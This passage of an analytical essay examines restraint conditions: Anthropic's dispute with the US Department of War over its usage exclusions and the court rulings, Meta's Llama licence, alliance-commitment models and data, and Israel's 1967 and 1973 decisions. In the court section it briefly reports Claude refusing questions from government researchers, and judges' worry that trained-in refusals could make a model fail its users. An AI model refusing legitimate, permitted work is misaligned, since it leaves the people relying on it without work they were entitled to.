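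Days after the report, Meta announced that it would let US government agencies and defence contractors use Llama for national security. Meta had set the military ban itself, so it could exempt customers it trusted. It could only object to military use by anyone else. Meta could refuse to publish its next model, but that would also deny it to every user who had kept to the licence, and the copy of Llama inside ChatBIT would still work.

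## When the customer rejects the condition: Anthropic and the US Department of War

In autumn 2025, the Department of War demanded that Anthropic delete its two exclusions. The department wanted to keep using the system without them, and it penalized Anthropic for refusing. This differs from the usual case, in which a supplier cuts off a customer for a breach. Nobody has shown that the department had broken the exclusions when it made the demand.

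### From agreement to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the exclusions were in the department's usage policy from the start. The department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 its AI office signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million and made awards with the same ceiling to Google, OpenAI and xAI. The record before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California contains no sign that officials saw Anthropic as a supply chain risk before March 2026.

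The dispute began when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept an "all lawful uses" clause. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. From December, Amodei and Michael, the department's negotiator, exchanged draft wording by email.

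On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand a general rule, ordering officials in a memorandum on AI strategy to put "any lawful use" language into all of the department's contracts for AI services. According to *When the Court Said Orwellian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, he also called in the memorandum for models "free from usage policy constraints" and treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning models that do not reliably behave as intended. The rule left Michael less room to compromise, because an exception for Anthropic would have given every other supplier a reason to ask for one.

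Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. Or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies put government orders first. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

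At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the department six months to phase it out and threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade any company that does business with the military to have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban would have stopped an airline that carries troops from using Claude to answer passengers' emails.

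Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment afterwards, on Monday 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received a letter the next day. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying "we are very close here". Two days earlier, he had described the company as a hostile party and an unacceptable threat to national security.

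Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. It filed both cases on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under one statute on 26 March. In Washington, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to suspend the designation under the other. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the department's AI supply during an active war, according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology. So the department could still exclude Claude from its own systems and contracts while both cases went ahead.

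### The threat to compel Anthropic

Judge Lin found the Defense Production Act threat inconsistent with the designation. Using the Act would have required the government to treat Anthropic as essential to national security, but three days after threatening to use it, Hegseth announced that the company was a danger to national security.

The two positions are not strictly contradictory. An army that depends on a factory whose owner it distrusts may want to compel deliveries now while it looks for another supplier. But government lawyers eventually emphasised the danger that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future model, and forcing an unwilling company to train that model would make tampering more likely. The threat is therefore much easier to explain as pressure in a negotiation than as a precaution against sabotage.

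Later events strengthened Lin's inference. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model that it offered for defensive cybersecurity work, and White House officials discussed working with the company on it. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency, part of the Department of War, began deploying Mythos. The government offered no evidence to explain why it would want such help from a company it suspected of sabotage.

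### Two statutes and two rulings

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) and Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), both written for government contractors, describe the majority's reasoning.

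| Question | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What might they do? | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
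| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes, and nothing suggested Anthropic had one | No |
| Did Hegseth consider milder measures? | The record shows no sign of it | He could reasonably prefer a clean break to a review of each system |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| When was notice due? | Before the decision, since nothing was urgent | Promptly afterwards |

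The two courts hardly disagree on the statutes. The majority accepted that section 3252 concerns hostile intent and that Lin could reasonably find none in Anthropic's conduct, but it held that Congress had written section 4713 more broadly.

The two courts disagree about the First Amendment. It forbids the government to punish a company for what it says, so both had to decide what had caused the exclusion. Lin pointed to Hegseth's announcement, in which he attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and to Michael's assessment, which listed the company's hostile manner in the press among the reasons its risk had grown. Nobody at the department had mentioned a supply chain risk until newspapers were covering the dispute. The majority answered that the department had done business with Anthropic throughout its years of advocacy on AI safety and had kept negotiating after Anthropic's chief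 executive published articles calling for limits. Lin thought the continued talks pointed to retaliation, because officials would have quietly made a deal once they had punished the company in public.

Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority's view, because he offered to drop the threat if Anthropic accepted the clause. A company that had criticised the department just as loudly and then signed would probably have kept its business. But the refusal doesn't explain the wider measures well. The Treasury and the federal housing regulator also stopped using Claude, though neither has a military role, and government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no statutory power to ban contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. Lin's case included those measures, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion. Both courts may therefore be right about much of what they reviewed, but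 they cannot both be right about the two designations, which Hegseth issued on the same day and for the same reasons.

Lin also found that the department had broken its own procedures. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while negotiating the contract with the company he was assessing.

### Open terms and trained refusals

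Lin viewed the exclusions as contract terms that Anthropic had stated openly, whereas Section 3252 is aimed at hidden acts such as planting malicious code. The department could reject the terms and buy from another supplier.

The majority started from Anthropic's control over training. According to MeriTalk, Katsas wrote that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", and that the department could therefore reasonably worry that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. Under this reading of section 4713, a developer that trains a restriction into its model is manipulating the product, even if it does so openly and for good reasons.

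The majority relied partly on two incidents. In one, Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at a government agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which used the commercial model. The other concerned a military operation abroad, and the two courts seem to have understood it differently. According to Steptoe, the majority cited evidence that Anthropic had claimed the operation would violate its terms. Judge Lin found only that an executive had questioned the use and that Amodei had assured the department the company did not object.

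If Lin's account is right, there is little evidence that Anthropic was about to enforce its two exclusions through training. But the majority asked only whether Hegseth's concern was reasonable. It also resolved ambiguities in the statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

The judges in the majority also worried that AI models are unpredictable in general. At the May hearing, Katsas said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other model of its kind. Unpredictability is a reason for caution about all of them, so it cannot justify excluding only Anthropic, which differed from the other companies because it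 had refused the customer.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only similarly hostile or deceptive acts because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the statute. Under a broader reading, a contractor that enforces a lawful restriction in good faith would have to give in to the secretary or risk being officially labeled a threat to national security.

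National Law Review warns that the majority's reading could apply to ordinary software companies, since many can push updates or suspend customers who do not pay. The reading could also apply to OpenAI, which claims more control over its deployed models than Anthropic had. If the department stopped trusting OpenAI, it could arguably exclude the company on the same ground.

A supplier that wants a restraint condition to hold can do little to enforce one that exists only on paper, but if it trains the model to refuse, the department may treat the refusal as a supply chain risk. A model that refuses to help plan a first strike would be an especially clear example of such a risk, because it would be built to fail the customer in a military operation.

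### The case since September

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either with the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had "transformed a statute aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that covers almost every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It also objected that the majority had excused the lack of advance notice by assuming that nothing Anthropic said would have changed Hegseth's mind. The company warned that if the ruling stands, American firms could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

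Foretek (2026) reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance. That claim is hard to accept if the ruling lets the department exclude a supplier for a restriction the supplier imposes openly and in good faith. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major panel rulings that sided with the executive since 2018. Those cases show that the court is willing to reverse such rulings, but a forecast would also need to count the times it declined to. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November.

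In the California case, the government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin refused to delay her August ruling, even for a week. That ruling was still in force after the D.C. Circuit's decision, so civilian agencies can use Claude, while the department can keep it out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

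The department has been slow to formalize the exclusion. By 19 October it had not posted an exclusion order on the government's contracting database, which Steptoe considers necessary to apply the ban broadly. Contractors have instead received individual contract changes and requests to certify that they do not use Claude. The ban covers use "as part of the performance of" a contract, and a company may not know whether that includes Claude-based software in its personnel office. Some may remove Claude everywhere to be safe, which would give the exclusion much of the effect of the wider boycott that Lin struck down.

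### What each side could do without the other

Whether a customer accepts a condition depends on its next-best supplier. Let V be what the unrestricted model is worth to the department, c the cost of living with the restrictions, and W the value of the best substitute. The department should accept the restrictions if

V − c > W, or equivalently c < V − W.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claude is worth 100 to the department and the best substitute is worth 70 (W). The department would then accept restrictions that reduce Claude's value by up to 30. If a competitor raises W to 95, the department will accept restrictions only if they reduce Claude's value by less than 5.

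OpenAI announced its agreement with the department within hours of the break, and news of Google's classified contract followed in April. Both companies accepted a form of the lawful-use clause. Their deals gave the department other models to use and showed that major developers would supply them on its terms. OpenAI said it had kept limits of its own, but Amodei told his staff that the protections in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater", according to an internal memo that The Information published. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from OpenAI and Google employees, who signed in a personal capacity. These employees could not withhold their employers' models, so the department still had the same alternatives.

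Anthropic reduced its own leverage by offering to help the department move to another supplier. A company trying to get the best price would have made leaving as difficult as possible. The offer suggests that Anthropic cared more about avoiding the two uses than about keeping the customer, and it weakens the charge that the company was holding the military hostage.

The department's refusal is harder to explain with this formula, because the department's spokesman had said it wanted neither of the forbidden uses. If that was true, c should have been close to zero, and Hegseth should have kept the model he admired. He evidently counted other objections in c. An exception would have broken the rule he had announced in January and let a company decide a question that he thought belonged to the government. Both objections would apply even if the department never built a fully autonomous weapon.

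Anthropic could have borne the loss of the agreement alone, which was worth at most $100 million a year on average. The designation and the boycott threatened far more of its revenue. The company estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and reduce its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be at least 20 times the agreement's average yearly value.

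Anthropic made that estimate when it had to prove harm to win its case, and the estimate assumes the courts would allow every measure. But some damage was visible before Lin's injunction. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions, and a partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The D.C. Circuit majority was unimpressed and noted reports that Anthropic's valuation had since passed $900 billion. Lin gave the company's later growth little weight because by then her injunction had removed most of the threat.

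Another supplier deciding whether to insist on a similar condition will look at what the government tried to do as well as what Anthropic lost. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared the same treatment. Anthropic could afford nearly nine months of litigation in two courts, but a small drone-software company probably could not, and it might accept the clause without mentioning its concerns.

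The dispute also hurt the department, which had to begin replacing a model it had praised. Some of its contractors had to rebuild products that used Claude.

### Command, reliability and rights

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that a company cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

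Thayer is right that dependence matters, because once units have planned around a model, its maker gains an influence that nobody voted for. But the department embedded Claude while the exclusions were already in force, and Anthropic offered to leave. "Veto" also overstates a contract term that the company had no technical means of enforcing. The government has a better argument about the future, because it would depend on Anthropic for each new version, and Anthropic might train the next one to refuse more.

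Anthropic gave two reasons for its exclusions. In an email of 15 January, Amodei told Michael that they were based on the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations. In court, the company also said that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Better test results could address the first reason but not the second, so a customer that hears both may reasonably suspect that no test result would be enough. Amodei could reply that only his objection to surveillance would remain if the models became more reliable.

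The lawsuits can protect Anthropic's right to explain in public why it refuses, but they cannot make the department buy Claude with the exclusions attached. Lin said that the department may choose another supplier. Even if Anthropic wins every remaining appeal, the exclusions will bind the department only if it wants Claude enough to accept them.

Congress, unlike the courts, could ban a use by statute. An "all lawful uses" clause would then no longer permit that use, whichever company supplied the model. A supplier that insisted on the limit would not lose business to a less demanding competitor, and the government could not complain that a private company had imposed it.

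The bills now before Congress would write only part of Anthropic's exclusions into law. The Senate committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 contains rules on human judgment in autonomous weapons, which overlap with one of the exclusions. Another Senate bill covers incident reporting by large AI suppliers to the Pentagon, according to The Vanguard USA. Such reports could show legislators where models fail in military use, but requiring a report does not forbid the use that led to the incident. To write Anthropic's other exclusion into law, Congress would also have to restrict the government's use of commercially bought data about Americans.

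## How conditional backing changes a protected state's choices

The Department of War could reject Anthropic's exclusions because other companies were willing to supply it. A small state that depends on one powerful ally has fewer alternatives, so a condition is more likely to change what the state does. For two centuries, powerful states have attached conditions to their promises of protection, and political scientists have compared the results.

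A patron is a powerful state that backs a dependent state, its client. If the patron promises to defend the client whatever happens, an enemy has good reason not to attack. But the client may then provoke the enemy, because the patron will bear some of the consequences. Economists call this moral hazard, which also occurs when drivers take less care once they are insured. If the patron promises less, the client may doubt that help would come at all.

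*The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, a 1984 paper by the political scientist Glenn Snyder, describes the two fears that result. One is abandonment, in which an ally fails to give the support its partner counted on. The other is entrapment, in which an ally drags its partner into a war the partner would rather avoid.

Strong states usually worry more about entrapment and weak ones about abandonment, but a weak state can fear both. Peh, Park and Paik (2026) give the example of Japan in the late 1950s, which hosted American bases and feared that they would draw it into a conflict with the Soviet Union and China. A client in that position might want its own restraint condition limiting what the patron may do from its territory.

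### When a client waits

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows what a patron needs for a condition against striking first to work. Backing is worth B to the client, and moving first gains it G. The patron helps a client that waited with probability s, and refuses one that struck first with probability r. A client that waits can expect sB. A client that strikes can expect G + (1 − r)B, since the patron may help it anyway. It therefore waits if

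(s + r − 1) × B ≥ G.

Suppose B is 100, G is 30 and s is 0.9. If r is 0.5, the left side is 40 and the client waits. If r is 0.3, the left side is 20 and the client strikes. If r is 0.5 but s is only 0.6, the left side is 10 and the client strikes. The condition can therefore fail because the client doubts the patron's promise, even when the threat is as believable as it was when the client waited.

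Even an honest patron may misjudge who started a war. If it does so with probability e, then s and r are both 1 − e, and the client waits if (1 − 2e) × B ≥ G. With the same values of B and G, this inequality fails once the patron is wrong more than 35 per cent of the time. That would be a high error rate for judging who started an invasion, but perhaps not for judging who sank a patrol boat or launched a cyberattack.

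B includes only support that the patron has not yet given. If 60 of the 100 is an AI model already running on the client's own network, B is 40. At s = 0.9 and r = 0.5, the left side is then 16, and the client strikes.

The threat to refuse help is often weak for another reason. *Ally provocateur* (Benson, Bentley and Ray, 2013) reviews two explanations of why a patron would fight a war it does not want. The patron may value the alliance more than it dislikes the war, or it may fear that the client will turn to another protector. A client that knows this will think the patron is unlikely to refuse, whatever the treaty says.

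### Five kinds of alliance

More than half of the alliances formed between 1816 and 2000 to deter attacks on a member contained something close to a restraint condition. The political scientist Brett Benson counted 259 such alliances in *Constructing International Security* (2012). Of these, 74 promised help no matter what, 139 promised it only if an outsider began the conflict, and 46 did not oblige the members to intervene automatically.

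An earlier article, Benson's *Unpacking Alliances* (2011), also covers alliances meant to change the existing order. Benson calls these compellent, because the members want to force another state to do something. The article counts 319 separate commitments, since one treaty can contain several. Its categories differ slightly from the book's.

| Type of commitment | When a member must help | Number | Result in the 2011 study |
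|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional compellent | In any war, including one its partner starts | 33 | Holder 249% more likely to start a dispute |
| Conditional compellent | If the target refuses a stated demand | 19 | No clear effect |
| Unconditional deterrent | In defence of the existing order, even if its partner moves first against a threat | 64 | Holder 25% more likely to face a dispute |
| Conditional deterrent | Only if an outsider attacks | 139 | Holder 18% less likely to face a dispute |
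| Probabilistic deterrent | Perhaps, since the text leaves a way out | 64 | No clear effect |

The Pact of Steel, which Germany and Italy signed in 1939, was an unconditional compellent alliance. Each country promised to support the other with all its forces in any war. In 1832, by contrast, Britain and France agreed to use force only if the Netherlands refused to withdraw its troops from Belgium.

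Benson looked at pairs of states year by year and recorded whether one had started a militarised dispute with the other, which means threatening, displaying or using force. He counted each pair in both directions, for a total of 172,196 observations. He controlled for whether both states were democracies, whether they were neighbours, how their power compared, how similar their alliances were and how long they had been at peace.

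The 249 per cent increase is from a 0.63 per cent to a 2.2 per cent chance of starting a dispute with a given state in a given year. Benson expects such alliances to form when the partners already agree on what they want to change, so some of the increase may come from that shared ambition rather than from the treaty. The evidence on conditional compellent alliances is much weaker. They account for only 35 observations and one dispute, too few to show that a stated demand makes an alliance safe.

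Conditional deterrent alliances reduced the chance that another state would start a dispute with the protected state from 0.63 to 0.52 per cent. The benefit was clearest for minor powers backed by a major power, whose chance of facing a violent dispute fell by 39 per cent. Unconditional deterrent alliances, which allow preemptive attacks, had the opposite effect. A major power promised this kind of backing by another major power was 174 per cent more likely to face violence.

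Schelling's idea of the reciprocal fear of surprise attack could explain this. If so, a condition against striking first might protect the client as well as restrain it. But governments also make sweeping promises when war is already close. Britain signed its alliance with Poland, which allowed preemptive action, a week before Germany invaded in 1939. The alliance hardly caused the invasion, but it is one of the sweeping promises that look dangerous in the data.

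### Whether the condition restrains the client

The 2011 results on deterrent alliances concern attacks on the client, but a patron worried about entrapment needs to know whether the client attacks others. Benson, Bentley and Ray tested this second question with 188,326 observations from the same period. They classed a state as "revisionist" if it had publicly demanded a change in territory, government or policy from the other state, and separated these states from the rest.

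Revisionist states with an unconditional deterrent alliance started a dispute in 109 of 159 observations, or 69 per cent. Those without one did so in 1,505 of 3,067, or 49 per cent. The study calls the effect of unconditional backing dramatic, but after controls, its published probabilities hardly differ between states with and without such an alliance.

| Revisionist state's alliance | Published chance of starting a dispute | Chance implied by the study's coefficients |
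|---|---|---|
| None | 32.13% | 32% (taken as the starting point) |
| Conditional deterrent | 32.23% | 35% |
| Unconditional deterrent | 32.49% | 47% |

The published probabilities appear to be sums of effects calculated separately for an average pair of states, between which disputes are very rare. In a logistic model, the kind used here, a factor multiplies the odds, so it moves a probability of one third much further than one near zero. The coefficients imply that an unconditional alliance multiplies a revisionist state's odds of starting a dispute by 1.87, and a conditional one by 1.14. A chance of 32.13 per cent means odds of 0.473, and

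0.473 × 1.87 ≈ 0.885, which is a chance of 0.885 / 1.885 ≈ 47 per cent.

On this reading, the condition removes most of the extra risk that unconditional backing creates, but it does not make a revisionist client more peaceful than it would be without an ally.

Even the larger gap is uncertain. The 159 observations are not independent, because the same alliance can appear year after year. The measure of revisionism is also suspect. Revisionist states started a dispute in half of their observations and other states in 0.3 per cent of theirs, so coders may often have noticed a state's demands only because a dispute had begun.

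Among states that were not revisionist, those with a conditional alliance were the least likely to start a dispute. Their chance was 0.18 per cent, against 0.24 per cent with an unconditional alliance and 0.31 per cent with none. A patron therefore has little reason to fear entrapment by a client that is content with what it has, though the patron may not know in advance whether a client is revisionist.

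### When a bolder client keeps the peace

A client that takes more risks is not always bad for its patron. *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts* (Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay 2013) models a challenger that can threaten a state to win a concession. The threatened state fights or gives in depending on how much war would harm it, which the challenger does not know. An ally's promise to help in wartime makes fighting more attractive to the state.

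Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two states are disputing something worth 100, which the target holds. The challenger demands half of it and would have a 30 per cent chance of winning all of it in a war. The target keeps 50 if it gives in. If it fights, it can expect to keep 70 minus its war losses, so it fights only if it expects those losses to be below 20. If its expected losses are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 60, it fights a third of the time.

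War costs the challenger 40, so fighting is worth 30 − 40 = −10 to it, while a concession is worth 50. A threat is then worth

1/3 × (−10) + 2/3 × 50 = 30,

and the challenger makes it. If an ally promises the target 40 in the event of war, the target will fight whatever its costs. A threat is now worth −10 and the challenger keeps quiet. No war takes place, so the ally never pays.

The result reverses if war costs the challenger only 20. Fighting is then worth 10 to it, so it makes the threat anyway, and the ally's promise raises the chance of war from one in three to certain. In the model, two states that both face such a challenger do not form an alliance.

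In this model the client never strikes first, so the useful kind of boldness is a willingness to resist. A promise to help only if an outsider attacks can preserve that willingness without supporting an attack by the client. In practice the distinction is less clear, because a client that feels safe may refuse a reasonable compromise without attacking anyone.

A patron that knowingly emboldens a client accepts a higher chance of conflict, and its willingness to do so can impress an enemy. Trager argues in *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States* that this makes emboldening a client a diplomatic signal.

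Patrons can also restrain clients by advising them during a crisis. Fang, Johnson and Leeds (2014), in *To Concede or to Resist?*, use a three-player model to show that an alliance affects both what the challenger demands and how the target responds. An ally's advice to settle influences a target that values the alliance highly. B plays this role in the waiting inequality, since a client with much to lose has more reason to listen. The ally can also fit its advice to the crisis, whereas drafters must write treaty conditions years before they know what the dispute will be about.

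But a client may avoid giving an answer. Kim (2025), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, uses the term "demand evasion" for cases where an American client leaves a repeated demand unanswered without provoking punishment. Kim studies costly strategic requests in general, but a client could treat advice to hold back the same way, for example by promising to study the matter while its army continues to prepare.

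### Fighting to earn a promise

The prospect of backing can make a state more aggressive even before it has an alliance. In *Fighting to Be Friends* (Yoder and Cohen, 2025), a patron is unsure whether a possible ally shares its aims. The possible ally can reassure it by taking a harder line against the patron's rivals, which may cause a war, or by making concessions to the patron's friends, which may prevent one.

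Suppose a state would lose 20 more from a war than it could gain, but fighting would raise its chance of an alliance worth 100 by 30 percentage points. The war is worth 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10, so the state fights. Yoder and Cohen show that this can happen even if the two sides in the war understand each other perfectly, because the state is fighting to convince a potential ally.

China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 helped persuade Stalin that Mao would be a reliable ally. China also had a more immediate reason to fight, since American troops were approaching its border. In a peaceful case, Australia accepted Japan's economic recovery, though it still feared Japan, partly to win an alliance with the United States.

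A patron may forbid first strikes but give its most generous support to allies that look tough. A state that hopes for more support may then conclude that the patron rewards confrontation and will forgive a breach.

An enemy may also launch a preventive attack before the promise takes effect, while the client is still alone. Benson and Smith (2021) point out that few shifts in power are as large as the formation or expansion of an alliance, and that the states an alliance targets often see it coming. A condition on the client's behaviour might reduce the danger of such an attack if the enemy believes it, but the client will still be stronger once the alliance exists.

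### Leaving the promise vague

Some patrons deliberately avoid saying what they would do, which Benson describes as a promise to intervene with some probability. A treaty can also create this doubt openly, through its terms. The Triple Alliance of 1882 between Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy covered only unprovoked attacks, so each member could decide that its partner had provoked the war. Other treaties, including the 1954 treaty between the United States and Taiwan's government, leave the choice to each country's "constitutional processes", under which a legislature may make the final decision.

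The waiting inequality gives no reason for such ambiguity. If a patron helps with probability q no matter who started the war, then s = q and r = 1 − q, so the left side is always zero. Ambiguity can restrain a client only if fighting without help would hurt it, and the fixed gain G leaves out that harm.

Suppose instead, again with invented numbers, that peace is worth 0 to both the client and its enemy. A war that the client starts is worth 50 to it if the patron joins and −70 if the patron stays out. A war that the enemy starts is worth −60 to the enemy if the patron joins and 40 if it stays out. Then

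- the client attacks if 50q − 70(1 − q) > 0, or q > 0.58;
- the enemy attacks if 40(1 − q) − 60q > 0, or q < 0.40.

A patron that has an even chance of joining a war restrains both its client and the client's enemy. The client would be tempted to fight if it were sure of the patron's support, and so would the enemy if it were sure the patron would stay out.

This doesn't always work. If the enemy would gain 80 without the patron's intervention and lose only 40 with it, the enemy attacks whenever q is below 0.67, and no single probability can deter both sides. The patron then has to make its backing conditional on whether the protected state is the attacker or the victim.

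An ambiguous commitment has an advantage when the patron cannot see who began the fighting, because the patron doesn't have to decide who did. *A Theory of Commitment Design* (Benson 2012) argues that doubt about whether the patron will intervene also gives both sides a reason to make moderate demands. Limiting the amount of help may be less effective, since a powerful state that enters a war will want to win and will find it hard to give only the help it promised.

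Schelling objected that an enemy who sees a loophole will take the threat less seriously. Benson replies that this objection ignores how a firm promise affects the client. Snyder's solution was to have the enemy believe that the patron will fight while the client believes that it probably won't. That may be hard to sustain, since both can work out that the patron has a motive to mislead them.

In the 2011 data, alliances with ambiguous commitments, called probabilistic alliances, had almost no measurable effect on whether other states started disputes with their members. This average could hide cases where ambiguity did deter disputes, because patrons may choose vague terms when a dispute is especially hard to manage.

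### Why states with conditions may differ from the start

Benson argues that a patron's choice of conditions depends on the patron's relative power, how much it values the client's security, whether the two want the same settlement, and whether the patron can observe who starts a war. Each of these factors could also affect whether the client goes to war, regardless of any condition.

The resulting bias can run either way. If patrons put conditions on the clients they distrust, those clients were already more aggressive, and the data will understate how much the conditions restrained them. If patrons drop conditions when an attack seems imminent, unconditional alliances will look more dangerous than they are. Benson, Bentley and Ray acknowledge that a patron may knowingly back a revisionist client without conditions because the threat is urgent or the patron sympathises with the client's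 aims.

The kind of government matters too. In *Careful Commitments*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds examined alliance treaties signed between 1815 and 2003 and found that alliances among democracies were more likely to promise consultation instead of committing members in advance to active help. They argue that democratic leaders face serious consequences for breaking a commitment and so avoid promises they might not keep. Democratic leaders may also choose different clients and watch them more closely. Both of Benson's statistical studies control for whether the two potential opponents are democracies, but not for whether the patron is one.

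Researchers could avoid some of these problems by following the same client before and after its patron changed the terms. They would still have to explain why the patron changed them, since a patron often adds a condition just after the client has frightened it.

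## Israel, South Korea, Taiwan and Ukraine under American conditions

The United States told Israel not to start a war with Egypt and Syria in 1967 and again in 1973. Israel struck first in 1967 but let its enemies strike first in 1973, which allows something close to a before-and-after comparison of a single client. In the 1950s, American governments also included conditions against attacking in their agreements with South Korea and Taiwan, and since 2022 they have limited how Ukraine may use American weapons.

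### Israel strikes first in 1967

In May 1967 President Nasser of Egypt moved troops into the Sinai peninsula and closed the Strait of Tiran, Israel's sea route to the south. In 1957, to get Israeli troops out of Sinai, the United States had assured Israel that it would support Israeli access to the strait. Israel was still waiting for Washington to keep that promise when Washington asked it for restraint.

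Israel also reported that an Egyptian and Syrian attack was imminent and asked for a public statement of American support. Rusk (1967), in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Johnson*, told the president that American intelligence did not confirm the report and that Abba Eban, Israel's foreign minister, would not press it.

On 26 May President Johnson twice told Eban that "Israel will not be alone unless it decides to go it alone", according to the State Department's Office of the Historian. Johnson repeated the warning in a letter to Prime Minister Eshkol on 3 June.

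On 28 May the Israeli cabinet put off military action, largely because of the warning Eban had heard in Washington. Israel attacked on 5 June and told the Americans that Egypt had started the fighting. Rusk had conflicting reports and could only guess who had, though he guessed correctly within hours. A smaller attack might have left him unsure for much longer.

Johnson had never explained what being alone would mean. The United States sent Israel no military help during the war and stopped arms shipments to both sides. According to *Telegram From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson in Texas*, Israel could apply for American equipment again a month later, but it had to show "real need" case by case. Johnson did not want to press Israel to leave the land it had captured, and in 1968 he agreed to sell it Phantom fighter-bombers.

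Israel fought mostly with French weapons, so France had more to withhold. President de Gaulle warned Eban not to shoot first and halted arms deliveries just before the war. But Israel already had the aircraft it needed, and the war lasted six days.

Some historians have asked whether Johnson privately gave Israel permission to attack. The editor of the 1967 volume found no record of it, but thought the Israelis may well have concluded that Washington would not mind very much. Sudetic's *Pre-Emption and Israeli Decision-Making in 1967 and 1973* puts more weight on public fear and on geography, since Israel was too narrow to absorb a first blow easily. Both explanations are plausible. Waiting was also getting harder, because Israel could not keep its reservists away from their jobs for long and the American effort to reopen the strait was making no progress.

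### Israel waits in 1973

At 3:50 a.m. on 6 October 1973, the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service warned Prime Minister Golda Meir that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. His source, the Egyptian Ashraf Marwan, put the chance at 99 per cent. The Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* describes what followed, and American documents record Washington's side.

| Time in Israel | What happened |
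|---|---|
| 8:05 | Meir meets her defence minister and generals, and in effect decides against striking first |
| 10:15 | Meir promises the American ambassador, Kenneth Keating, that Israel will not strike first |
| About 12:00 | An aide wakes Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, in New York |
| Soon afterwards | Kissinger tells the Israeli embassy that there must be no preemptive strike |
| 14:00 | Egypt and Syria attack |

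An earlier condition from Kissinger influenced Meir's decision, but his warning that morning could not have, because it came about two hours after she had made her promise. *The October War and U.S. Policy* (Burr, 2003) reports, from a record of 7 October, that Kissinger had advised Israel's ambassadors, "whatever happens, don't be the one that strikes first".

At the 8:05 meeting the chief of staff, David Elazar, proposed destroying the Syrian air force at noon, which he said would give Israel a huge advantage and save many lives. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, refused to strike even five minutes before the enemy did. Meir called the idea "very tempting, but this is not 1967", according to the minutes in Ynetnews' *Morning of Yom Kippur War*. She expected to need American weapons and diplomatic support, and feared losing them if the world blamed Israel for the war.

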